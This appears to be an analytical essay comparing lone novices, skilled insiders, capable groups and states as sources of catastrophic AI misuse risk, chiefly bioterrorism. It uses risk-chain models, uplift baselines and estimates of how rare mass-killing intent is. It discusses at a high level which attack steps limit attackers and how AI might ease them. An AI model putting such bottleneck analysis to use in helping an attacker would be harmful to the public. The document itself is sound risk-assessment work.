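# Who Poses the Greatest Risk of Catastrophic AI Misuse: Many Individuals, a Few Capable Groups, or States

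## What it means for one class of actor to dominate the risk

Catastrophic AI misuse means deliberately using an AI system to help cause death or destruction on a very large scale. Most of the literature concerns biological weapons, with cyberattacks a distant second. General-purpose AI models explain science, plan projects and write software for a very wide range of people, so the companies that build them and the governments that regulate them have to decide whom to guard against.

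The possible actors differ greatly in skill and resources. A novice with a chatbot may want to kill people but not know how. A trained scientist with a grudge may already have access to a laboratory. A funded group, such as a violent sect, can hire chemists and rent buildings, and a state weapons programme can employ hundreds of people for decades. Novices are by far the most numerous and the least likely to succeed. A state could probably build a catastrophic weapon, but its leaders would risk losing their country by using it. Researchers disagree about which class accounts for most of the danger, partly because they define the classes differently and mean different things by "most".

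### The classes of actor

The broadest division is between lone actors, capable groups and states. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research organisation GovAI, uses the older term "lone wolf" and defines it as one person, or up to five, whom no organisation or state directs. Its examples include Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", and Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 letter attacks in the United States. Ivins worked in a government biodefence laboratory, which is a good reason to divide lone actors into novices and skilled insiders. A novice has no specialist training in the relevant field, and at most a general science degree. A skilled insider has expert training and often legitimate access to a laboratory or computer system.

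A capable group is a non-state organisation with money, several trained members and its own facilities. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. Such a group can have more to spend than a small state programme. According to estimates collected by Righetti, Aum spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction of all kinds, while South Africa spent about $30 million on its biological programme and the Soviet Union about $35 billion.

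Righetti's scheme has five tiers, sorted by headcount, training, facilities and budget. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses four tiers for biological attacks. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also uses four, taken from earlier work on AI and biological misuse. The three schemes match the classes above only roughly.

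| Class | Righetti | Anterola and colleagues | Shanghai AI Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | One to five people with at most an undergraduate degree and a home set-up; $10,000 to $1 million | Novice with basic science training; above that, a semi-skilled tier at master's level | Less than undergraduate knowledge of biology, home facilities |
| Skilled insiders | One to five people with relevant doctorates, perhaps with access to a university facility; $10,000 to $1 million | Expert team with doctorates and laboratory access | Solo actors with post-doctoral expertise |
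| Capable groups | Up to tens of relevant doctorates; $1 million to $100 million | No separate tier | Tens of researchers |
| States | Two tiers, "plausibly" and "likely" state-affiliated; $10 million to $10 billion | State programmes | No separate tier; the highest is a group of hundreds of researchers |

These mismatches make results harder to compare. Righetti's scheme places a disgruntled postdoctoral researcher with two friends far from a sect with its own laboratory, but Anterola and colleagues would probably count both as an "expert team". If a study finds that lone actors dominate the risk, those actors may be people with doctorates. Even the meaning of "novice" varies, since Righetti counts a biology graduate as a non-expert, while Shanghai AI Lab considers the same person too well trained to be a novice.

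One alternative to classes is to score each attacker separately on skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, as Zhang (2026) does in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Zhang's examples include a radicalised graduate researcher and a five-person criminal gang. The researcher knows the science and has months to spare, but has almost no money. The gang has money and skill with AI, but knows little about its target and wants a quick return. A label such as "moderately capable" would fit both but hide that they need different kinds of help. This is a fair objection to classes, which remain in use mainly because nobody can estimate how many attackers have each combination of the six attributes and what they intend. Judging who dominates the risk requires those estimates.

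Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, add another complication. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort actors by what they can do with such a model, from ordinary users through skilled developers and professional teams to well-resourced actors. They argue that the interaction between tiers matters more than any one tier, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to run. If a novice then does harm with the altered model, it is not obvious which class of actor to attribute the harm to.

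### What counts as a catastrophe

Thresholds for catastrophe vary by orders of magnitude. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, set theirs at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Righetti's estimate covers epidemics, defined as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people. OpenAI's safety policy sets the threshold for "severe harm" at $100 billion. Righetti's and OpenAI's thresholds are similar, since Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion. At the same rate, the $1 billion in the state laws corresponds to about 120 deaths.

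Which class of actor dominates the risk can depend on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Many more people are able to kill 50 people than 10,000, so a class that causes most of the smaller events may cause few of the larger ones.

### Expected harm

To compare a common, feeble threat with a rare, powerful one, analysts multiply probability by size. For each class:

expected harm per year = number of actors × share who try in a year × chance of success × harm per success

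The total risk is the sum of the risks from each class. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a class of ten million attempts catastrophic misuse each year. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and a success kills 100,000 people, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. But almost every year would bring no deaths, and about one in a thousand would bring 100,000.

Published models use the same product but divide the factors differently. Anterola and colleagues combine the first two factors into the number of attempts per year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) allows each actor more than one attempt, an assumption that fits professional cybercriminals better than someone planning a massacre.

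Capability, the chance that an attacker succeeds, is itself a product. An attacker has to complete every step in a risk chain, the series of steps from intention to harm, so the overall chance is the chance of completing the first step, times the chance of completing the second given the first, and so on. Six steps at 50 per cent each give an overall chance of about 1.6 per cent, and making one of them certain doubles that to about 3.1 per cent. But if one step has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the overall chance cannot exceed 1 in 1,000, however much help the attacker gets with the other five. Anterola and colleagues apply this reasoning to biological attacks, where help with information may add little while the physical steps remain very hard. They also note that an attacker who can complete a step by any of several routes has a better chance than any single route would give, so a model that assumes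 only one route will understate the risk.

### Agents and tools

Three of the four factors depend at least partly on technology. The share who try depends mostly on people, and Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complained that scholars of human extinction had neglected this factor. In the essay's thought experiment, World A contains many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world, and virtually every citizen has access to them. World B contains one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. Judged by technology alone, B is safer. But if everyone in A is a pacifist and everyone in B is a psychopath, B is more dangerous. A risk needs both an agent who would act and a tool to do it with, which Torres calls the "agent-tool coupling".

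The share who try is zero among the pacifists of world A, so the formula gives zero risk however many weapons they have. Real populations are neither all pacifist nor all psychopathic, so their risk is not zero. Torres gives a second example, about accidents. If 500 people each hold a button that would end civilisation, and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, the chance that somebody does so within the decade is 99 per cent. The calculation is the same for deliberate presses, so a small probability of malice per person gives the same result if enough people have a powerful enough tool.

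AI matters here because the people who want to cause catastrophic harm have mostly lacked the means. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse AI risk, restates an argument by the writer Holden Karnofsky that the people who know how to make a biological weapon hardly overlap with those who want to use one, and that AI could give the second group the skills of the first. The formula must therefore use the chance of success among those who actually try. An average over the whole class would mislead if its ablest members are also the least inclined to violence. The share who try may also rise with the chance of success. In Righetti's AI scenario, that share doubles among people without doctorates in laboratory biology, on the assumption that an easier attack tempts more people.

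### Baseline risk and uplift

The baseline risk from each class of actor is the expected harm that would exist without AI. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus this baseline, summed over the classes. Uplift is the increase in an actor's capability from using AI, compared with using other available tools.

Measuring a model's uplift requires a baseline, and choosing one is not simple. Murray and colleagues compare attackers who use AI with attackers who use practically none. OpenAI's policy uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a new open model with the tools and proprietary models already in circulation. They reason that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. A new model could therefore show a large uplift against the first two baselines and almost none against the third. Assumptions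 about the attacker also change the baseline, and Zhang writes that evaluators who leave them unstated measure "a delta against a different zero".

The weakest actors do not necessarily gain the most from AI. Righetti concentrates on lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that novices still lack practical laboratory skill, and that people with basic university training may benefit more because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry body's paper based partly on interviews with experts, describes two separate dangers. AI may lower the barriers to entry, and it may increase the harm that already sophisticated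 actors can do. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios and found no consistent tendency for AI to help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. Their estimates of uplift came from expert judgement and from language models standing in for experts, so they are closer to informed opinion than to measurement.

### Four meanings of "dominates"

A class may dominate the risk in at least four senses. It may be the most likely source of the next attack. It may account for the largest share of expected deaths, or for the largest share of the increase in those deaths due to AI. Or it may be the class where a given amount of effort on prevention would avert the most harm. The figures in the following table are invented and serve only to show that a different class can come first in each sense.

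| Class | Attempts per year | Chance of success, without AI and with it | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year, without AI and with it | Increase due to AI | Deaths averted per year by the best safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1 | 0.01% → 0.1% | 100,000 | 10 → 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Skilled insiders | 0.02 | 5% → 15% | 200,000 | 200 → 600 | 400 | 180 |
| Capable groups | 0.01 | 20% → 25% | 300,000 | 600 → 750 | 150 | 375 |
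| States | 0.001 | 80% → 85% | 2,000,000 | 1,600 → 1,700 | 100 | 34 |

Novices make nearly all the attempts, so the next attack will almost certainly come from a novice and will almost certainly fail. Skilled insiders make the most successful attacks. States cause more than half of the expected deaths, although they attack only once in a thousand years. Skilled insiders account for more than half of the increase due to AI. The last column assumes that, for the same cost, the best measure against each class would prevent 80 per cent of the harm from novices, 30 per cent from insiders, 50 per cent from groups and 2 per cent from states. On that assumption, the money should go to stopping groups.

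The most useful column depends on the reader. A police force planning for next year needs the count of attempts. An AI company has most influence over the increase due to AI. In the example, safeguards that eliminated this increase would save 740 lives a year and leave the other 2,410 expected deaths. A government can also reduce the baseline. The best measure against groups averts 375 deaths, more than AI adds for that class, so it cannot work by restricting AI alone and would have to be something like infiltration or surveillance.

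Anterola and colleagues divide cyberattackers into five tiers and estimate the harm that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add. The total is about $68 billion a year, and the two least skilled tiers account for about 73 per cent of it, through phishing, business email fraud and ordinary malicious software. The inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, and they describe the dominance of the low tiers as a modelling choice. Even on those assumptions, most of the total comes from small thefts and frauds. A threshold of $1 billion for a single incident would exclude nearly all of them, and who dominates would then depend on the remaining $18 billion, from the three more skilled tiers.

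## Many weak actors against a few strong ones

Cybercrime suits large numbers of weak actors, because a person with little skill can send a million phishing emails and needs only a few of them to work. Killing thousands of people is much harder, and having many attackers adds little risk if almost every attempt fails. The philosopher Toby Ord expects numbers to matter more as biotechnology spreads. In an interview quoted in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, a blog post critical of his estimates, he said that wider access makes the pool of people who might want a worldwide catastrophe "thousands or millions of times larger". Strong actors have always been few. *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks*, an article in *CTC Sentinel*, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, cites a count by the weapons expert Seth Carus, who found that no more than eight state biological weapons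 programmes ran at the same time between 1915 and 2015.

So the comparison depends on whether the chance of success rises faster with strength than the number of actors falls.

### The risk-chain model

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model of this trade-off. Each actor has a single quantity called power, which roughly combines skill and resources. To cause a biological release, an actor has to complete a risk chain of N steps. The chance of completing a step rises with power along a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve, from nearly zero for very weak actors to nearly one for very strong ones, with a steep climb in between. Power follows a power law across actors, so weak actors are extremely common and strong ones are rare.

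Many S-shaped curves would serve. A convenient one, for an actor of power x, is

s(x) = x^k / (x^k + d^k)

Here d is the difficulty of the step, and an actor whose power equals d has an even chance of completing it. The sharpness k determines how abruptly that chance rises as power passes d. When k is very large, actors below d almost always fail and actors above d almost always succeed. When k is small, even weak actors sometimes succeed.

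If all the steps are equally hard and independent of one another, an actor completes the whole chain with probability s(x)^N. Under a power law, the number of actors with power x is proportional to x^(−α), where α measures how fast the numbers thin out. Multiplying the two gives the relative number of successful attackers at each level of power:

successful attackers at power x ∝ x^(−α) × s(x)^N

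For actors far below d this product behaves like x^(kN − α). If kN is greater than α, the chance of success grows faster than the numbers shrink, and the commonest successful attacker has power

x* = d × (kN/α − 1)^(1/k)

For example, if k = 1 and α = 2, x* is 1.5d with five steps, d with four, and 0.5d with three. With two steps, x* is zero, so the weakest actors are the most common culprits.

Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern. If a biological event occurs, the perpetrator is probably a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps in an attack falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one most limits what actors can achieve. The finding about the likely perpetrator assumes that an event has happened, so it would hold equally well whether attacks came once a decade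 or once a millennium.

### A million weak actors and a hundred strong ones

The crossover is easier to see with only two kinds of actor. Suppose a million weak actors and a hundred strong ones each make one attempt. A weak actor completes each step with probability 0.1 and a strong one with probability 0.9. These figures are invented and far too high for real attacks, but only the ratios matter here.

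| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53 | 2% |
| 5 | 10 | 59 | 14% |
| 4 | 100 | 66 | 60% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 | 93% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 81 | 99% |

Removing a step from the chain multiplies the weak actors' expected successes by ten and the strong actors' by only 1.1, so the ratio of weak to strong successes rises ninefold. Because weak actors outnumber strong ones 10,000 to one, the two groups have equal expected successes when the chain has slightly more than four steps. Total expected successes rise from 69 with five steps to 1,073 with three, and weak actors account for nearly all of the increase.

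A ninefold increase in the number of weak actors shifts the balance as much as removing one step, so a thousandfold increase, the low end of Ord's range, has about the same effect as removing three. The number of strong actors matters just as much. If there were eight, the most state programmes Carus counted at one time, they would have fewer than five expected successes on a five-step chain, compared with ten for the weak actors. Whether strong actors dominate therefore depends on the slope of the power law as well as the length of the chain, and nobody has measured that slope for people who might commit mass murder.

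### Easing steps instead of removing them

Technology can change the balance without eliminating any step. In the five-step example, raising the weak actors' chance from 0.1 to 0.2 at one step doubles their expected successes to 20, still well short of the strong actors' 59. Raising it to 0.2 at all five steps gives 320, more than they would achieve if one step disappeared. By this arithmetic, an assistant that helps a little at every step could matter more than a specialised tool that solves a single problem.

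Weak actors gain more even if everyone receives the same help. Suppose a tool doubles every actor's odds at every step, so that a chance of 0.1 (odds of one to nine) becomes 0.18 and a chance of 0.9 becomes 0.95. Expected successes rise from 10 to about 200 for weak actors, and from 59 to 76 for strong actors, who had little room to improve. Real AI systems may well help skilled people more than unskilled ones, which would need to be measured, but they would have to favor the skilled heavily to cancel an advantage this large.

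Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, use Sandberg and Nelson's model in this way. ESM3 is an AI model for designing proteins, and one version is free to download. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four steps of a seven-step chain easier. They reason that easing several steps in effect shortens the chain, and they contrast this with the view of Peppin and colleagues (2025) that today's biological AI tools are unlikely to raise real-world risk. Their reasoning is mathematically sound, but they describe their step-by-step ratings as subjective, and the ratings cover only whether the model might help, not how much. Raising a step's chance of success from 90 to 95 per cent, for example, makes the step easier but makes almost no difference to the outcome.

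It matters, then, which steps were stopping people. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) divides an attack into six steps, from forming the intention to the final release, and roughly rates the chance of success at each. The ratings are high for the first three steps, which are mostly thinking and gathering information, low for the next two, which are practical, and medium for the last. If these ratings are right, the first three steps are hardly obstacles, and only AI help with the later ones would change much. The paper calls its ratings notional, however. It also judged that AI could not yet reliably replace a whole step, but that judgment applied to the tools of early 2024.

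### Testing the assumptions

The number of steps depends partly on how an analyst divides up the attack. One analyst may count six steps and another seven in the same attack. If an analyst splits one step into two and adjusts the probabilities to match, the result stays the same, because a step with a chance of 0.1 becomes two steps with a chance of about 0.32 each. If the analyst gives each new step the old chance of 0.1, the weak actors' expected successes fall tenfold even though the attack hasn't changed. Sandberg and Nelson's result about shorter chains is sound as a comparison between a task before and after some obstacle disappears, but the number of steps an analyst lists is not in itself evidence that strong actors dominate.

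The assumption that the steps are independent is a more serious problem, since it can hide a small group of very able people inside a large class of weak ones. Suppose that one per cent of the million weak actors are experts with a chance of 0.9 at every step, while the rest have a chance of about 0.09. The average chance at each step is still 0.1, but with five steps the class now produces about 5,900 expected successes instead of 10, nearly all of them from the experts. These experts would be skilled insiders, and a model with a single scale of power can account for them only by moving them up the scale. It then matters greatly whether "power" means money, staff or knowledge, because a disgruntled specialist may have plenty of knowledge but no money or staff.

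Failures can also be correlated across actors. If the same safeguard stops a million people, a single failure of that safeguard improves all of their chances at once. This correlation does not change the expected number of successes, but it clusters them in time. Weak actors might appear harmless for long periods, and then several might succeed within a short one.

The worked example also allows each actor only one attempt. AI might increase the number of attacks each attacker attempts as well as the number of attackers, as *Quantitative AI risk assessment* notes of cyberattacks, and repeated attempts help weak actors more than strong ones. If every actor could try each of the five steps five times, with each try independent of the others, a weak actor's chance per step would rise from 0.1 to 0.41, and weak actors as a class would have about 11,500 expected successes, against 100 for the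 strong. Repetition on that scale is unlikely for a biological attack. Each attempt takes money and time and gives the police another opportunity to notice, and somebody who failed for lack of skill will probably fail again.

The example also assumes that everyone tries, but very few people want to kill on a mass scale, and willingness may differ sharply between a government that could lose its country and a person who expects to die in the attack. If only one in ten of the strong actors went ahead while all the weak ones did, the strong would have about 6 expected successes with five steps, compared with 10 for the weak. A ninefold difference in willingness affects the comparison as much as one step in the chain.

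Finally, a successful attack by a strong actor may do more harm than one by a weak actor. With three steps, weak actors cause 93 per cent of the events in the table, but if a strong actor's success kills twenty times as many people, strong actors cause most of the deaths. The chance of success and the harm are also related, so an analyst can't simply multiply them as if they were independent. *Towards Risk Analysis* points out that a more dangerous disease may be harder to obtain, which lowers the chance of success, and that a more severe outbreak may draw a stronger public-health response, which limits the harm. An attacker can usually raise the chance of success by attempting a less harmful attack, so the case that strong actors pose the greater risk is most convincing where the threshold for catastrophe is highest.

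### Montague's hardest step

*Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) considers only global catastrophes. Montague, a scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, takes up Sandberg and Nelson's point that one very hard step can determine who is able to finish the chain of steps leading to a catastrophe. Montague argues that such a step exists and that neither weak actors nor well-meaning scientists who make mistakes can complete it.

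Montague argues that a global biological catastrophe would require an agent that spreads by itself over large areas, since otherwise it could reach no further than its delivery system allowed, like a chemical weapon. The agent would also have to be new, because defenders respond much faster to a disease they recognise. Its makers would have to design, build and test it many times, learning from the results each time. Montague estimates that at least 99 per cent of how an organism spreads depends on the world it enters, so nobody can predict its spread from the design alone. The developers would need realistic tests, which are slow and expensive, and would have to repeat them after every change. Novelty adds to the difficulty, because the attacker knows as little about a new organism's behaviour as the defenders do. Montague considers several shortcuts and concludes that each one fails, gives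 the attacker away or offers no net saving.

Montague puts this step at tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the ones before it. Suppose that in the five-step example, a weak actor's chance at one step is one in ten million and a strong actor's is one in ten, with the other four steps unchanged. The strong actors then have between six and seven expected successes, and the weak actors have about 0.00001. Even if AI made the other four steps certain for every weak actor, all million of them together would have only 0.1 expected successes.

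Montague also doesn't expect AI to make the hard step easy, because the obstacle is missing data about the outside world, which more intelligence does not supply. Montague compares the problem to the equation Y = X + 7, which no amount of mathematical skill can solve without another fact.

The remaining actors are deliberate and well resourced, but they are not mainly states, which Montague thinks avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. Montague is concerned instead with ideological organisations large enough to pay for the work and small enough to escape notice, such as Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneeshpuram commune, whose members carried out a food-poisoning attack in Oregon in 1984. Montague therefore expects controls on access to biotechnology to do little, since an organisation able to afford the testing could also afford to get round them, and advises governments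 to use their intelligence services to look for the extensive traces such a programme would leave. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches nearly the opposite priority. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because the technology was lacking, that many people and groups would be motivated to attack if it became widely available, and that the most valuable measures are therefore those that keep it from poorly resourced actors.

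Montague presents the hardest-step argument as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson but misdescribes their position. In the introduction, Montague attributes to them the view that biohackers and disgruntled students, though individually a very small threat, are as a class "the bulk of the danger". In their abstract, however, Sandberg and Nelson write that a perpetrator "would likely be highly powered". Montague's conclusion that weak actors matter less is thus close to their main result. The two papers differ on what happens as technology improves. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, weak actors can overtake strong ones as a source of risk once enough steps are eliminated, while Montague holds that the step that matters will remain. Nelson's later writing does not fit Montague's description either. In an article that Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Nelson and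 Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complain that the focus on individuals leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

### Objections to the hardest step

Montague offers the model as theory "in the absence of empirical data". Its central multiplier ranges from tens of thousands to tens of millions, a span of three orders of magnitude, and no experiment or historical record supports either end. The qualitative point, that an organism's behaviour outside a laboratory is hard to predict, is much better supported than the multiplier.

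A hard step also favours the strong only if strength helps with it. In the example, the strong dominated because their chance at the hard step was a million times better than that of the weak. If both had one chance in ten million, the totals would be tiny, but the weak would be ahead again, by the same 100 to 66 as in a four-step chain. Montague thinks strength helps because money buys repeated tests. But Montague's argument that AI will not remove the obstacle relies partly on the claim that complex natural systems are hard to predict however much data anyone collects. The more the argument relies on that claim, the less clear it is that a rich organisation could succeed either. Aum Shinrikyo, one of the two models for the dangerous middle-sized group, had tens of millions of dollars and still failed in its attempted biological attacks, which required a much less demanding programme than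 the one Montague describes. Perhaps nobody can complete the step at present, but that is a different conclusion from saying that capable groups are the main danger.

Montague calls weak actors "unable" to produce such an agent, but the arguments given support only the weaker claim that an untested design would almost certainly fail. The purpose of a risk chain is to multiply small chances by large numbers, so the chance of success shouldn't be rounded to zero first. Montague may still be right that the product is negligible, but showing this would require estimates of that chance and of the number of people who would try.

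Montague's argument is narrower than its title suggests. Montague accepts that known diseases remain dangerous, treats smallpox as a special case, and suggests that the model may not apply to farming because farms are more uniform and predictable than the wild. An outbreak far short of a global catastrophe could still kill tens of thousands of people. Righetti, using a threshold of 10,000 deaths, estimates a small but real chance that lone actors will cause an epidemic in any given year. This does not contradict Montague, who is concerned with events perhaps thousands of times larger.

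Skilled insiders are the hardest actors to fit into Montague's division between weak and strong. Montague counts the developer of a weapon as the actor and treats whoever releases it as only as potent as the developer. This is reasonable for a group that makes and uses its own weapon. It fits poorly when one person misuses what a well-funded institution has made, because that person has little money and no programme but can skip the hard step, which the institution has already completed. In the original five-step example, a weak actor who starts with three of the steps done has a one in a hundred chance of success instead of one in a hundred thousand. A hundred such people would be expected to produce one success, a tenth of the number expected from the million who start from nothing.

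## How rare the intention to kill on a mass scale is

Hardly anyone able to attack would try, although the examples so far mostly assumed that everyone would. Righetti estimates that in a given year about 0.03 science graduates per million would seriously try to start an epidemic, a rate roughly 2,000 times lower than the annual US homicide rate of five to eight per 100,000 people. Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed agreed that the motive is exceptionally rare today, but several thought an attempt was plausible once in a generation. Researchers disagree more about whether trained people are more or less likely than untrained people to have this motive, and whether it would stay as rare if attacks became easy.

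### What an attacker has to want

Some people would tell a pollster that humanity deserves a plague, but fewer would press a button to start one, and fewer still would spend months working towards it. Righetti counts only people who put in at least a month of serious, sustained effort, since the work would take at least that long. Such a person must want to kill a great many people, accept killing indiscriminately, choose an unfamiliar weapon and keep going. Most terrorists do not meet all of these conditions.

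Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as they can. They want publicity or political change, and a bomb or an assassination gets them that with far less trouble than mass killing would. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, observed that even villains generally "require a world in which to achieve their goals".

A contagious disease also kills people on the attacker's own side. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and other weapons that do not spread from person to person. This risk may deter lone actors less, because they have fewer comrades to protect.

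Attackers also tend to prefer methods that have worked before, and no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. But an unfamiliar method does not always deter attackers, and it may even appeal to someone who wants attention. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the attacks of 11 September 2001 because of its "scale and complexity", but they went ahead anyway.

Persistence matters most for people without training. Righetti asked specialists and forecasters how likely a science graduate would be to succeed at the laboratory part of the task. The median answer was 0.8 per cent after three months of work and 7 per cent after a year. Would-be attackers who lose interest after a few weeks therefore add very little to the risk.

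These four conditions often go together. A believer in a coming apocalypse may want mass death, not care who dies, and be willing to work towards it for years. Separately estimating the share of people who meet each condition and then multiplying the four shares would make such people seem rarer than they are.

### Pinker's argument from rarity

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2018), a psychologist known for documenting the long decline of violence, argues that few people want to commit mass murder. His evidence is that bombings and sabotage are within many people's reach, yet remain rare enough to make headlines. Of the few who do want to, he argues, only some could make an effective biological or cyber weapon, only some of those would succeed, and only a "sliver of the sliver of the sliver" would end civilisation.

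In 2017 Pinker backed this view with a $400 bet against the astronomer Martin Rees, who had wagered that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. In their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), they explain that they postponed settling the bet because they could not rule out a laboratory origin for Covid-19. But the bet covered accidents as well as attacks, so even a settled result might provide no evidence about how many people want to cause a pandemic.

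Bombings are rare, which is good evidence that few people want to kill whoever happens to be nearby, but some do. The United States had 845 mass shootings between 1976 and 2018, of which 158 were in public, or about four a year. Pinker's conclusion also depends on the later fractions in his argument staying small, and AI might increase one of them, the share of would-be killers who are competent. Rees agrees that a lone genius would probably fail, but replies that one success would be too many if the damage spread worldwide.

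### Estimating a rate

Righetti tried to estimate Pinker's first fraction using four kinds of evidence. The figures below are attempts per million people per year.

| Evidence | Rate given in Righetti's main text | How Righetti uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Plots involving weapons of mass destruction | 0.01, for science graduates | Estimate |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents | 0.1 | Estimate |
| Extreme beliefs, combined with how often people act on such beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
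| Survey of specialists and forecasters | 1 to 100 for doctoral-level biologists, 0.01 to 100 for science graduates | Upper bound |

For the first estimate, Righetti used a database of plots involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which someone pursued a biological agent other than a toxin. At least half of the attackers whose education is on record had a degree. Six or seven cases among 21 million science graduates over 30 years is about 0.01 per million per year. Many of these plotters would not have wanted an epidemic, but other plots probably went unrecorded, and Righetti assumes the two errors roughly cancel.

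As a check, Righetti used the researcher Rose Hadshar's list of organisations that had sought such weapons since 1970. Hadshar judged which of them would have pursued a pandemic if biology had been easier, and found one strong case and six possible ones. This gives a rate of about 0.002 per million. The strong case is Aum Shinrikyo, which had too many members working on weapons to count as a lone actor under Righetti's definition.

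The rate of assassination plots against US presidents in Righetti's main text appears to be about 40 times too high. Righetti counts 32 plots since the Second World War. In an appendix, Righetti divides them among an average of 175 million adults over the whole period and gets one plot per 400 million people per year, or 0.0025 per million. This is correct, since 175 million adults over almost 80 years make about 14 billion person-years. But in the main text, Righetti divides the 32 plots by 400 million person-years and gets 0.1 per million.

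Righetti's estimate from beliefs starts with apocalyptic, misanthropic and radical environmentalist ideas, extreme versions of which could justify an epidemic, rather than with a count of past biological plots. Righetti estimates from the sizes of online communities and internet search volumes that about 0.2 per cent of American adults hold some version of these beliefs, and that between 2 and 8 per cent of those adults might support an extreme version. Based on jihadist terrorism and far-right violence in the United States and civil disobedience by British environmentalists, Righetti estimates that between one in 600,000 and one in 6,000 extremists would act each year. If between 10 and 50 per cent of those attacks were attempts at a pandemic, the median result is one attempt in ten years among 210 million Americans, or about 0.0005 per million per year. Righetti treats this method as a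 lower bound because it leaves out people with no clear ideology.

Righetti and colleagues asked 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction, what share of experts and of non-experts would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon. Typical answers were about 10 per million experts and 0.1 per million non-experts. Two respondents' answers implied that one person in a thousand would try. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question, and gives the survey less weight than the other evidence.

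Righetti adopts rates of 0.3 per million for doctoral-level biologists, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. The first two rates could plausibly be as low as a tenth of these values or as high as ten times them. Righetti chose the rates by judgement, but 0.03 is the geometric mean of the estimates from weapons plots (0.01) and assassinations (0.1). Correcting the assassination estimate to 0.0025 would lower that mean to 0.005, about a sixth of the adopted rate.

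Other comparisons suggest that the adopted rates are high. Public mass shootings in the United States occur at about 0.015 per million adults per year, and Righetti thinks attempts to cause an epidemic are more than ten times rarer, which would put them below 0.0015. Yet the adopted rate for people without a science degree is nearly as high as the rate of public mass shootings, and the rate for science graduates is twice the mass shooting rate. In the appendix, Righetti averages the evidence from incidents and beliefs to get 0.001 per million, a thirtieth of the rate adopted for science graduates.

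If all three rates are too high by the same factor, correcting them would not change how novices and skilled insiders rank against each other. But the risk from lone actors as a whole would be lower relative to the risk from capable groups and states, which the estimate does not cover.

### Inference from almost no events

The main argument for the higher rates is that many plots never become public. In the United States, state and local police have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they prevent, and would-be attackers who give up may leave no trace. Righetti cites one poison with about eight publicly recorded American incidents this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists believe more than ten people a year in the country intend to use it, over 30 times the recorded rate.

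The adopted rates can be right only if many attempts are missing from the public record. If they held for everyone in Righetti's three groups (150,000 biologists, 20 million science graduates and 200 million others), there would be between two and three serious attempts a year, or about 80 over the period the weapons database covers. The database has 13 cases, and not all of those plotters wanted an epidemic, so the public record would have to be missing at least five out of six attempts. This is possible, but the evidence for it is mostly the private opinion of specialists.

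Even a complete record would leave wide uncertainty. In the main text, Righetti treats the evidence as equivalent to two relevant attempts in 30 years. If attempts occur independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average runs from about a quarter of a case to seven cases in 30 years. This thirtyfold range reflects chance alone and does not include uncertainty about which cases count.

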